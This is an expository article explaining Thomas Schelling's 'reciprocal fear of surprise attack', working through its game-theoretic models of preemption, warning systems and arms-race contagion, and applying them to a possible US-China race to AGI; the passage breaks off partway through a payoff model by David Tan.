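# Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack and the Race to AGI

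## Schelling's problem and the terms it needs

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of conflict that arises when two armed sides would both prefer peace, but each fears that the other will strike first, and that fear gives each a reason to strike. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, named the problem in 1958, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether it will recur in a race, chiefly between the United States and China, to build machines that can do most of the mental work people do.

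Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, began with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both men would be glad for the burglar to leave quietly, but one of them may still shoot. The burglar may fire first because he thinks the householder is about to fire, or because he thinks the householder expects him to fire. The second reason is as good as the first, and the chain of expectations can continue indefinitely.

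Schelling was interested in the possibility that fear might reinforce itself. Nothing the two men want would explain a death here, and self-defence hardly explains it either, since each would be defending himself against a man who was only defending himself. But each man is slightly tempted to shoot first, though not enough to do so for that reason alone. He then considers that the other man may be tempted too, and that the other man is considering the same about him, and his motive to shoot may grow with each step of this reasoning.

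Schelling's problem arises only if a surprise attack brings an advantage and both sides would still rather have no war than win one. Without that advantage, neither side has a reason to hurry. If one side would rather win a war than have no war, it will attack for that reason, and no theory of fear is needed to explain it.

The problem requires only a lack of confidence between the parties, not enmity. Schelling thought the burglary logically equivalent to the case of two business partners who could each run off with the joint funds and who each slightly suspect the other of thinking about it. A gang under police pressure is in the same position, because the others are tempted to kill the member who might talk, and he is tempted to talk to save his life.

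Schelling granted that the idea might be logically wrong but still dangerous, because people who believe a situation is explosive may behave accordingly. He wanted to know whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. The payoff tables he tried first produced no gradual spiral. He had to add warning systems that make mistakes to get one from rational players.

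### Why nuclear forces posed the same problem

By the late 1950s most people accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could each obliterate the other. Schelling asked why it would then matter who struck first, since no country gains much by outliving its enemy by a day. His answer was that the first strike could target the bombers and missiles the other side would need to retaliate, rather than its cities. If the strike destroyed enough of them, the attacker might escape retaliation altogether. Deterrence therefore depends on how much of an arsenal would still work after an attack, rather than on its size in peacetime.

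In *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling remarked that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of survival. A tenth of 2,000 is 200, so an enemy who strikes first should expect the same retaliation from either force. But the larger force is more dangerous because its owner has more reason to strike first. The owner of the 200 safe bombers can use all of them whether he moves first or second, while the owner of the 2,000 can use all of them if he strikes now but only about 200 if he waits to be attacked. This hardly matters in quiet times, but when the radar shows something odd, he stands to lose 1,800 bombers by waiting, and his enemy, who can work this out too, has good reason to worry about what he will decide.

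Schelling illustrated the general point with gunfighters. The revolver of the Old West created a kind of balance because either man could kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die. Whoever drew first lived, so each man had a reason to draw and knew that the other did too. If a man who had been shot always lived long enough to shoot back with unimpaired aim, the two would be as evenly matched as before, but drawing first would gain nothing, and neither would have much reason to fear that the other would try it. Schelling wrote that "the stability of the balance" keeps the peace in this second case, and that equality has little to do with it. A nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back.

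Schelling accepted some odd conclusions. On this view, a weapon that can kill only civilians, and cannot touch the enemy's missiles, is profoundly defensive because it gives its owner no incentive to go first. A weapon built to seek out missiles and bombers is provocative. An even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be discouraging, but a shield that reliably saved a large part of the striking force might be all that deterrence needs. A government that is not planning a surprise attack should want to give up some of its secrets, because it gains by letting the enemy see for itself that no attack is planned. This was the unorthodox idea behind President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection.

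### RAND in 1958

The burglar and the gunfighters come from two papers that Schelling wrote in 1958 for RAND, a private non-profit corporation that did research under contract to the US Air Force. The burglar is in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which dates from April. The gunfighters and the bombers are in the second paper, which followed in December. In November, RAND had circulated another paper, the one that did most to persuade American strategists that the danger was real.

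In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the belief, nearly universal in the West, that deterrence was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter, who directed RAND's studies of strategic air power, thought this belief ignored what a first strike could do to the weapons meant for retaliation. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the missiles to carry them, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Rovere was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if each bomber were kept at a separate site, in a shelter that could survive anything except being inside the crater, its chance of surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

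Survival was only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A force meant to strike back must also be cheap enough and safe enough to run in peacetime, receive an order to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past fighters and missiles, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The attacker can study the defender's performance at every stage and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter was scornful of analysts who took comfort in these uncertainties. The enemy has a much better idea than the defender of how accurate its own missiles are, and the defender's ignorance will not deter it.

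Public information was often wrong as well. Many people believed that a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and ready at all times. According to figures given to Congress in 1956, each bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, including flights without bombs. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett, whom Wohlstetter respected, had drawn reassuring conclusions in 1956 by assuming that a hydrogen bomb would not fit in an intercontinental missile. It would fit, but this was still secret when he wrote.

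Wohlstetter thought deterrence was feasible but difficult, and that merely matching Soviet bombers and rockets missed the point. He published a revised version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* (Wohlstetter, 1959). Others thought he was too pessimistic. They argued that a handful of surviving weapons is enough to deter anyone, and that almost nothing can upset such a balance once it exists. The disagreement over whether stability is delicate or robust has never quite ended, and it revives whenever a new technology seems to threaten the weapons that are supposed to survive.

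Historians also disagree about whether Schelling, Wohlstetter or their colleague Bernard Brodie first had the idea of stability, as Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Schelling acknowledged a large debt to Wohlstetter. The emphasis on forces that can survive an attack seems to have come from Wohlstetter, and Schelling did not share it at first.

The historian Benjamin Wilson, on whose work Gavin draws, traced Schelling's notion of stability to macroeconomics, whereas most accounts derive it from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. In the late 1940s Schelling had trained in modelling whole economies in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, and in 1951 he published a textbook on the algebra of national income. In such models one person's spending is another person's income, so a new dollar of spending leads to further rounds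 of spending. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar, each round is smaller than the last and total spending rises by five dollars. Economists call this case stable. If people spent the whole dollar, the rounds would never shrink, and a small disturbance would make total spending grow or fall without limit.

Schelling applied this reasoning to fear and borrowed the economists' term "multiplier". A scare on one side alarms the other, whose alarm then alarms the first, and the situation is stable if each round of alarm is smaller than the one before. To judge stability in this sense, one has to imagine a shock and trace how each side would react. Comparing the two arsenals is not enough, because equal forces can be unstable and very unequal ones can be stable.

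### The terms

Several terms from this period recur in arguments about AI. *First-strike advantage* is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first. For the gunfighters, it was the difference between living and dying. *Second-strike capability* is the power to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. If both sides have it, a first strike ruins the attacker too, and the usual result is *crisis stability*, which means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. A long peace does not prove crisis stability, because the two sides may not have faced a crisis during it.

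The word "stability" is imprecise on its own. Gavin cites the arms-control scholar James Acton, who observed that people have been calling for a new definition of "strategic stability" almost since the phrase appeared, and that its supporters have never agreed on one. Analysts now also apply the word to cyber weapons and AI, and its meaning is no more precise. Schelling's examples illustrate crisis stability, which is a narrower idea.

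An early attack can also be either preemptive or preventive. A side makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other is about to strike, and a *preventive attack* because it expects the other to be too strong later. It would have been preemption if Moscow had launched its bombers in 1958 on a report that American bombers were already on their way. It would have been prevention if Moscow had launched them because the Americans would soon have missiles in submarines that nobody could find. The burglar's problem is one of preemption and lasts a few seconds. Prevention responds to threats that develop over years, and a side may attack preventively even if it doesn't believe its rival means harm today, because it is unsure what the rival will do once nobody can stop it.

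*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. That includes launching nuclear weapons, so a country that is far ahead in AI but could still lose its cities to a rival's missiles does not have a decisive advantage.

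### The question for AI

Unlike the burglar, who fears being shot, a government that has fallen behind in an AI race fears its rival's lead, which may grow over months or years and injures nobody until the rival uses it. For most of that time the motive to act is preventive, and it becomes something closer to preemption only if the lead seems about to become decisive. In an AI race, "acting first" can mean speeding up one's own programme to arrive before the rival, or attacking the rival's programme by sabotage or force. If one side speeds up, the other has a reason to attack, and the fear of attack is in turn a reason to speed up, preferably in secret.

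It is also uncertain whether both sides would prefer peace in the sense Schelling's problem requires. A government might value a decisive advantage more than a future in which neither side has one. It would then race out of ambition, and reassurance would do little to slow it. Gavin suspects that, for new technologies in general, what states want to do with them may matter more than which ones they have. But if both sides would settle for a world in which neither dominates, a question remains. If either side's lead could become decisive, and each knows that the other fears this, does the fear push both to act first?

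## How fear turns into attack in Schelling's models

In chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling began by writing the spiral of fear down directly. One side estimates the chance that the other simply prefers to attack. Next it estimates the chance that the other suspects it of preferring to attack, then the chance that the other believes itself to be under suspicion, and so on without end. If these estimates are P1, P2, P3 and so on, and any one of the motives would be enough for an attack, the overall chance of attack is

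1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)…

With estimates of 10, 5 and 2 per cent for the first three, the total is already about 16 per cent.

Schelling dropped this formulation because it has no rule for generating the series. Someone who knows the first two numbers cannot work out the next one, so he has to guess each number separately for as long as he has time and stamina. Schelling could imagine special games that would supply a formula, such as one where a roulette wheel decides whether each player learns the other's true motives and whether he learns what the other has learned. But he doubted that such games would explain much about the general case. He wanted a model with a few fixed numbers in which each side's expectations would follow from the other's.

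### A game in which fear is all or nothing

In the game Schelling settled on, each of two sides either attacks or waits. If both wait, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and the side it strikes gets −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Schelling wrote *h* for the value of striking alone, so *h* is 0.5 in this example.

These payoffs make an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Both sides do best if neither attacks, but waiting is safe only if the other side also waits. A side does better to wait if the other is certain to wait (1 against 0.5 for attacking), and to attack if the other is certain to attack (0 against −0.5 for waiting). Schelling assumed that two rational sides will choose peace if both can see that it is the best outcome. He admitted that this assumption is questionable if peace is only slightly better than a successful strike, because one side might then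 attack just to be safe.

Schelling then added a chance, *P*, that a side which ought to wait will attack anyway. *P* could represent irrationality, an accident with the attacking force, or the possibility that the side prefers war. Each side has its own *P*, and both sides know both values. He had to fix these values at the start to see whether a known risk would create further fear.

Suppose that *P* is 0.2 for each of two sides, Red and Blue. If both decide to wait, the chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance that Red alone attacks by mistake is 0.16, and so is the chance that Blue alone does. Red's payoff is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the two cancel, and waiting is worth 0.64. If Red attacks deliberately while Blue has decided to wait, there is a 0.8 chance that Blue does not also attack by mistake. Attacking is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5, or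 0.4. Waiting is still better, so both sides wait.

With *P* at 0.8 for each, the same sums give 0.04 for waiting and 0.1 for attacking.

| What the two sides decide | No mistakes | *P* = 0.2 for both | *P* = 0.8 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| This side attacks, the other waits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This side waits, the other attacks | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

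In the last column, the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Red and Blue each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 0. Each would get 0.04 if both waited, but only a binding agreement could secure that outcome.

The change from one game to the other comes at a definite point. If Red subtracts the value of attacking from the value of waiting, the answer simplifies to

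(1 − Red's *P*) × (1 − *h* − Blue's *P*)

This difference is positive as long as Blue's *P* is below 1 − *h*, which is 0.5 in the example. Red's *P* makes the difference larger or smaller but never changes its sign. The same is true for Blue, so peace is stable if both values of *P* are below 1 − *h*.

One dangerous side is enough to make both sides attack. Suppose that *P* is 0.8 for Blue and 0.2 for Red. Red now expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it will attack out of fear that Blue will attack irrationally. If Red waited, Blue would prefer to wait too, expecting 0.46 rather than the 0.4 it would get from attacking. But Blue can work out that Red will attack, so its rational choice is to attack as well, which gives it 0 instead of the −0.1 it would get by waiting.

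This means that fear does not compound between rational players, which people who cite Schelling for the idea of a spiral of fear often miss. If the basic risk is below the threshold, it gives neither side a reason to attack. Each side knows this is true of the other, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If the risk is above the threshold, it is reason enough to attack, even without any worry about the other side's fear. The chance of an attack therefore either stays at the level of the basic risk or becomes a certainty.

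The shift from waiting to attacking can be abrupt. If Red's *P* stays at 0.2 while Blue's rises slowly from zero, both sides' expected payoffs fall slightly with each increase, but both keep waiting until Blue's *P* reaches 0.5. Red's *P* doesn't affect this threshold as long as it is the smaller of the two. Just below the threshold, Red's expected payoff is about 0.25 and Blue's is about 0.55. Just above it, both attack at once and get nothing.

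Schelling checked the result with a game in which the players take turns, each turn representing one more cycle of "he thinks I think". Small risks add up over the turns, so a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack at each turn comes to about 51 per cent over 14 turns. If the total risk is too high, whoever has the first turn attacks immediately. Otherwise nobody chooses to attack. Dividing the same total risk among more turns makes no difference. So if the householder and the burglar both knew the true odds, and the odds were low enough, they could agree not to shoot and neither would have a reason to cheat.

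In the same game, the ability to surprise an enemy can harm the side that has it. Let *P* be 0.6 for Blue and 0.2 for Red. Red expects 0.12 from waiting and 0.2 from attacking, so both sides attack and both get 0. If Red could not surprise Blue, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from waiting. Red would wait, Blue would know this and wait too, and both would be better off. Red wanted to attack mainly in self-defence, but it would not have attacked without the hope of winning by surprise. Schelling applied the same logic to his two business partners, who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

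### The general rule

The threshold of 1 − *h* depends on the symmetrical payoffs in the example. Schelling also gave a rule for any payoffs of this kind. A side should hold back as long as

*P* / (1 − *P*) < cost of mistakenly attacking / cost of mistakenly failing to attack

where *P* is the chance that the other side will attack. The cost of mistakenly attacking is the value of peace minus the value of striking alone. The cost of mistakenly failing to attack is the value of a simultaneous attack minus the value of being struck while waiting. In the example both costs are 0.5, the ratio is 1, and the threshold for *P* is again 0.5.

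The rule can be used to see which changes are dangerous. Suppose that being struck while waiting is worth −9 instead of −0.5, with everything else as before. The loss from mistakenly failing to attack is now 9, which is 18 times the loss from mistakenly attacking, so a side should attack if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that the other will. Neither side has become more aggressive, but being caught is now so much worse that a risk both could have ignored is enough to start a war. Those who think that a rival's lead in AI could be decisive are in effect claiming that the loss from failing to attack is large.

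A second-strike capability makes fear less likely to turn into attack. Suppose retaliation is so certain that striking alone is worth −10, a simultaneous attack −10.5 and being struck while waiting −11. Going first is still an advantage, but a mistaken attack leaves a side 11 worse off, while a mistaken failure to attack leaves it only 0.5 worse off. A side would have to be about 96 per cent sure of being attacked for attacking to be the better choice.

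Some governments may value victory more than peace, in which case *h* is above 1 and attacking is the better choice even if the other side is harmless. Schelling pointed out that such a side may still hold back if it doubts its surprise will succeed. Suppose victory is worth 1.5 to each side and a surprise attack works half the time. The expected value of striking alone is then 0.75, so peace is preferable again, and the threshold for *P* is 0.25. Similarly, the two sides of an AI race may not both want peace, but uncertainty about whether a bid for dominance would work could still put them in the same position as two sides that do.

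### Where fear does compound

Schelling's model produced the spiral he was looking for once he assumed that the householder and the burglar in the hallway could act from nerves. In this version, the more likely the householder thinks the burglar is to shoot, the more nervous he becomes, and the more likely he is to fire even though he would prefer not to. The burglar sees this and grows more nervous himself. Each increase in one man's chance of firing raises the other's, which Schelling represented with a pair of linked equations.

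If each man's chance of firing rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises, a fright that initially adds 3 points to one man's chance ends up adding 4 to his and 2 to the other's. If each responds by nine-tenths of a point, the same fright adds nearly 16 points to one and just over 14 to the other. If they respond point for point, their chances keep rising until somebody shoots. The spiral dies out only if the two response rates multiplied together are less than 1.

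Schelling was not satisfied with this model as an account of rational behaviour. The men in it only become more or less likely to shoot, rather than choosing between shooting and waiting. He could not see why a rational man, after another look at the burglar, would decide to attack "somewhat more probably" than before. He called the theory "physiological rather than intellectual". A government might behave this way if it decides by a vote. Members with different values would vote for war at different levels of danger, and if the result also depended on who was absent that day, the chance of a majority for war would rise steadily with the danger of attack.

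Schelling also showed that fear can lead a single rational decision-maker to attack if his warning system makes mistakes. A radar operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and set off a "retaliation" against an enemy who has done nothing. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors. For a given system, though, requiring less evidence before responding makes a missed attack less likely and a false alarm more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack has good reason to accept more false alarms, and each one may start a war.

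In this model *R* is the reliability of a side's warning system, meaning the chance that it detects an attack in time to prevent surprise. *B* is the chance that a false alarm leads the side to attack, and it rises as *R* rises. *A* is the chance that the side attacks for some other bad reason. The total chance of a mistaken attack is therefore

*P* = *A* + *B* − *AB*

An attacker achieves surprise only if the other side's system fails, so the value of striking alone falls from *h* to *h*(1 − *R*). If the two sides are alike, they both still prefer peace as long as

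*P* < 1 − *h*(1 − *R*)

A more reliable system raises this limit, which is good, but it also raises *P*, because it comes with more false alarms.

Each side has to choose how sensitive to make its warning system. It should increase the sensitivity until the harm from additional false alarms equals the benefit of additional protection. Protection is worth more if the enemy is more likely to attack, so a rise in the enemy's *B* will normally lead a side to raise its own. A side can ignore its own *A* when it makes this choice, because if it is going to attack for no good reason, it doesn't matter how well its radar works.

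Schelling gave no numbers for this model, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose *h* is 0.9, *A* is 8 per cent for both sides, and *B* is 0.3 times the square of *R*, so that a system which caught every attack would have a 30 per cent chance of producing a false alarm. With no warning systems, each side's chance of attacking is 8 per cent and its expected payoff is about 0.85. Each side would do better by installing a system, but once both have chosen the best setting in response to the other's, the systems are about 52 per cent reliable, each side's chance of attacking is about 15 per cent, and its expected payoff is about 0.72.

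In this example both sides prefer peace below a limit of about 56 per cent, so neither comes close to deciding on war. The risk of war has still nearly doubled, because each has taken a reasonable precaution against the other. If *A* rises from 8 to 9 per cent on both sides, each side's total chance of attacking rises by about two percentage points once both have readjusted.

Schelling considered two ways the sides might arrive at such settings. In the first, they watch each other and keep adjusting, each treating the other's current setting as fixed. As with the two nervous men, the process settles only if the product of the two responses is less than 1, and the multiplier for any shock has 1 minus that product in its denominator. Schelling noted that an enemy that turns up its sensitivity becomes more likely to attack by mistake, but also harder to surprise, which makes one's own false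 alarms more harmful. If this second effect is strong enough, the best response is an exception to the general tendency: one becomes less sensitive, and the spiral does not start.

Alternatively, each side may have to choose its setting without seeing the other's. It may know what the other's radar can do but not what instructions the operators have. Schelling found that the settings at which the first process comes to rest are also an equilibrium of this game, where neither side could gain by changing its own setting alone.

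Both processes leave the two sides in another prisoner's dilemma, this time over the sensitivity of their warning systems, since both would be better off if both lowered it. Schelling thought economists would recognise the problem, because each side's protection against surprise harms the other while its protection against false alarms helps the other, so both have too much of the first and too little of the second. If the two sides are alike and must have identical warning systems, their best bargain is to have none. That bargain fails if *h* is above 1, because each side would prefer to attack if there were no chance of detection.

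A bargain of this kind would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count radar stations, but the setting depends largely on how long a government will wait to be sure and what risks it will run in an emergency. If the agreement fails, the result may be a war, and it would then be too late to object. The two sides also can't rely on better technology to solve the problem. Schelling noted that an improved system may make matters worse if it leads each side to settle on a higher rate of false alarms.

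Schelling ended the chapter with two armed watchmen who patrol the same building in the dark. Each is tempted to shoot on sight because the man he meets may be a burglar. They would both be safer if they could agree to wait a little longer before firing, but the possibility of real burglars limits how long they can safely wait. In the same way, two governments that might come to trust each other will keep their warning systems more sensitive if they also fear a third.

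### What later theory changed

For many years hardly anyone extended these models. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, wrote that Schelling's model was apparently the first substantial published game about international strategy. He thought it anticipated the theory of games with incomplete information, in which players do not know each other's motives. Mathematicians had not yet developed that theory in 1960. Schelling avoided the need for it by making both values of *P* public, and his result that fear does not compound depends on this assumption.

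The assurance game also took time to attract attention. The political scientist Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to describe the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbours less safe. According to O'Neill, most game theorists had either never heard of the game or thought it trivial, because one of its outcomes is ideal for everyone. Jervis suspected that if states with such payoffs still ended up in an arms race, they did so partly because they did not understand their situation. This is close to what Schelling had found. Two rational sides who know they are playing an assurance game ought to be able to keep the peace.

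In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed that private doubts are enough to bring the spiral back. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while the other builds loses *d*. Building costs *c*, and a government that builds alone also gains a small advantage, μ. The cost *c* includes political and moral costs as well as money. It differs between governments, and each knows only its own. Even the highest possible cost is less than *d*, so every government would rather build than be caught unarmed.

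A government whose cost is less than μ will build regardless of what the other does. There may be very few such governments, but no government can be sure it isn't facing one. A government whose cost is only slightly above μ would prefer mutual restraint but builds because of this small risk. More governments will then build, so those with somewhat higher costs build too, followed by those with even higher costs.

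A made-up example shows how quickly this can spread. Suppose that a government loses 20 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.1 if it alone builds, and that the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Only 1 per cent of governments would build even if they were sure the other side would not. The risk of facing one of them leads every government with a cost below about 0.3 to build, which is 3 per cent. Repeating the same reasoning raises the share to about 7, 15, 31 and 62 per cent, and then to everyone. Nearly all of them would have been content if neither side had weapons. Each government works through all these steps before it acts, so an observer would see both governments build at once, without seeing fear grow gradually first.

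Baliga and Sjöström gave an exact condition for this outcome. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of possible governments with a cost of *c* or less. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible *c*, the only equilibrium is one in which every government builds, however small μ is. They called this the multiplier condition. It holds if governments are spread fairly evenly over the range of costs. It fails if those with low costs are scarce enough, because the chain then has a gap in it. Suppose that *F*(*c*) is (*c*/10)² instead, with μ at 1, so that the share of governments that would build regardless is again 1 per cent. There is now an equilibrium in which the contagion stops at just under 2 per cent. (An equilibrium in which everyone builds also exists, as it always does in this model.)

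Whether fear compounds depends heavily on what each side knows about the other. In their model, contagion cannot occur if one government's cost is common knowledge, and the multiplier condition also fails if each side knows roughly what the other's cost is. Contagion also does not occur if there are only two kinds of government, greedy ones and those that only want security, and the greedy ones are rare enough. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied that case in 1997. The spiral requires a continuous range of possible rivals, so that there is always another one who is only just willing to hold back.

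Talk can stop this kind of spiral, at least in theory, even if lying carries no penalty and nobody can enforce a promise. This is surprising because every government in the model wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström let each government send either a conciliatory or an aggressive message before it decides whether to build weapons. They found an equilibrium in which normal governments and very tough ones both sound conciliatory. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to do whatever the other does, sound aggressive because this lets them know what to expect. Two aggressive messages lead both governments to stay unarmed, while one message of each kind leads both to build weapons. After two conciliatory messages, normal governments stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the other government is very tough.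 Baliga and Sjöström's example of a very tough government that sounded conciliatory was Hitler's, which signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

The talk works because it removes the fairly tough governments, the next link in the chain, from the group that sounds peaceful. If the governments that would build regardless are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero. Baliga and Sjöström note that talk does not solve the problem if the danger comes from an imperfect warning system, as in Schelling's model, or if both sides see so large an advantage in moving first that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They add that the two sides could always ignore each other's messages.

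In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) applied the same reasoning to launching an attack, which is a faster and more drastic act than building a weapon. Two sides of equal strength dispute a prize worth 1, and a side that strikes first raises its chance of winning from one half to one half plus θ. War costs each side φ, and each also has a private cost of attacking. Under certain conditions on these costs, war is certain even though hardly any government would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. Suppose that θ is 0.3, that φ is 0.29, that the value of the prize is proportional to the share a side holds, and that private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.295. About one government in thirty would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful, but all of them end up attacking.

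The chain starts only if some governments would rather attack an unsuspecting rival than keep the peace. In this model, that requires the cost of war to be less than θ, which cannot exceed half the value of the prize. A nuclear war would cost far more than that unless the first strike prevented retaliation. The model therefore gives reason to fear a spiral mainly between states that can disarm each other with a first strike.

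Fear does not always lead to aggression, either. In the bargaining model of *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, it discourages the other side's aggression, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and a driver who expects the other to keep going will swerve. A show of toughness may prevent a war in chicken, but it may start one in an assurance game, where aggression encourages aggression.

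In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell considered two nuclear powers that can both retaliate. He explained the usual argument that even they may be in danger. Each would suffer terribly in any war, but if war seems likely enough and striking first offers any advantage, a preemptive attack may look like the least bad choice. This is the 96 per cent case in the example above. The argument leaves open how two sides who both want to avoid war would become so sure that it was coming.

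Powell studied a class of games that contain real first-strike advantages but in which the chance of a general nuclear exchange is zero. He identified four general conditions that are together sufficient for this, and concluded that analysts of crisis stability had focused too narrowly on the advantage of striking first, which is only one of several interacting factors. O'Neill's survey describes the work as a game of escalation with complete information, so his result does not contradict what Baliga and Sjöström found about private doubts. In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell (2009) studied a version with more than two nuclear powers and found that a crisis is completely stable if states will strike first only when they think war is more than (*M* − 1)/*M* likely, where *M* is the number of powers. This threshold is two-thirds with three powers and 80 per cent with five, so the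 condition becomes harder to meet as more powers join.

All of these models take the crisis as given, but states may behave differently before a crisis if they know how dangerous one would be. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, built a model in which each side's incentive to launch nuclear weapons first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. He found that a strong incentive to strike first makes conventional war much less likely. If this is right, states that know they are in Schelling's predicament may take more care to avoid a crisis.

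## The view that waiting means losing

States can try to avoid a crisis only if they can tell one from ordinary life. Nuclear powers usually can, because they build weapons and then leave them in their silos for decades. Some writers think a race to AGI allows no such gap between building a weapon and using it. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that if AGI is as hard to control as its critics fear, making it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that holds back while its rival goes ahead in secret then has nothing to fire in return. If he is right, Schelling's predicament is worse with AGI, because neither side has a second-strike capability and the first strike looks like ordinary research.

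This view has support in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged the government to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes racing, quotes President Trump's version of the view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Some critics accept part of the argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubted that a lead in AI would amount to domination.

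### Two kinds of first strike

Writers on AI use "first strike" to mean either deploying AGI before a rival does or attacking the rival's programme. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, preemption means launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI so that the rival cannot deploy first. Such a launch destroys nothing the rival owns, at least at first, but it endangers the side that launches even if the rival never responds, because that side may lose control of the system. A launch may also have no hostile purpose. A company might release a new model simply to please its customers, and a foreign government could not be sure that this was not the decisive move.

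Rendall and colleagues also consider the other kind of strike, in which a state uses cyberattacks or bombs against a rival's data centres. According to *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a report on the German technology site WinFuture, a US expert proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence. Such an attack is as sudden and violent as the one Schelling's contemporaries feared, but it targets computers and leaves the victim's missiles untouched. The attacker gains time but must expect retaliation. The side that is behind has the most reason to attack this way, whereas the side that is ahead has the best chance of deploying first.

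In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) feared that one side would break an agreement and race to superintelligence in secret. He also wrote that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", referring to strikes that would disable the enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gained a permanent lead.

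### How much suspicion a side can tolerate

Schelling's general rule gives a way to measure how much the fear of coming second matters. Keep the payoffs of his first example (1 for peace, 0.5 for striking alone and 0 if both strike), but let a side that waits while the other strikes get −*L*. "Striking" here means racing to deploy AGI. (The values of *L* are illustrative and the arithmetic comes from neither Schelling nor any writer on AI.) Racing by mistake then costs 0.5 and waiting by mistake costs *L*, so a side should hold back only as long as the chance that its rival is racing stays below

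0.5 / (0.5 + *L*)

If *L* is 0.5, as in Schelling's own example, each side can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that the other is racing. The limit falls to 10 per cent if *L* is 4.5, and to 1 per cent if it is 49.5. A government would need remarkably good intelligence to be 99 per cent sure that its rival had no secret programme.

People who hold this view think *L* is very large. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a nation that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If a government treats coming second as infinitely bad, any suspicion is enough to make it race. A higher payoff from striking alone also reduces the suspicion a government can tolerate. If *L* is 4.5, raising that payoff from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the tolerable suspicion from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

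Waiting by mistake hurts a country only to the extent that coming second is worse than both sides racing. If a reckless race would be worth −4 to each side, and coming second −4.5, then a country that waits by mistake loses only 0.5, and under the rule the tolerable suspicion is back at 50 per cent. Anyone arguing that a country must race therefore has to show that a race would turn out much better for it than coming second.

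### The suicide region

David Tan, who works in finance, set out to show in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that the danger of a reckless race would not hold either side back, however great it was. He adapted models that economists use to decide when a firm should make an investment it cannot undo. These models usually favour delay when the outcome is uncertain, but Tan argued that this advice fails when only the winner gets the prize and everyone would suffer from a disaster.

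His model has two equal sides. AGI is worth *V* to the side that deploys it first, and deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and does what its makers want. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*, regardless of who caused it. The side that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the expected payoffs are

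- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − π)*D*

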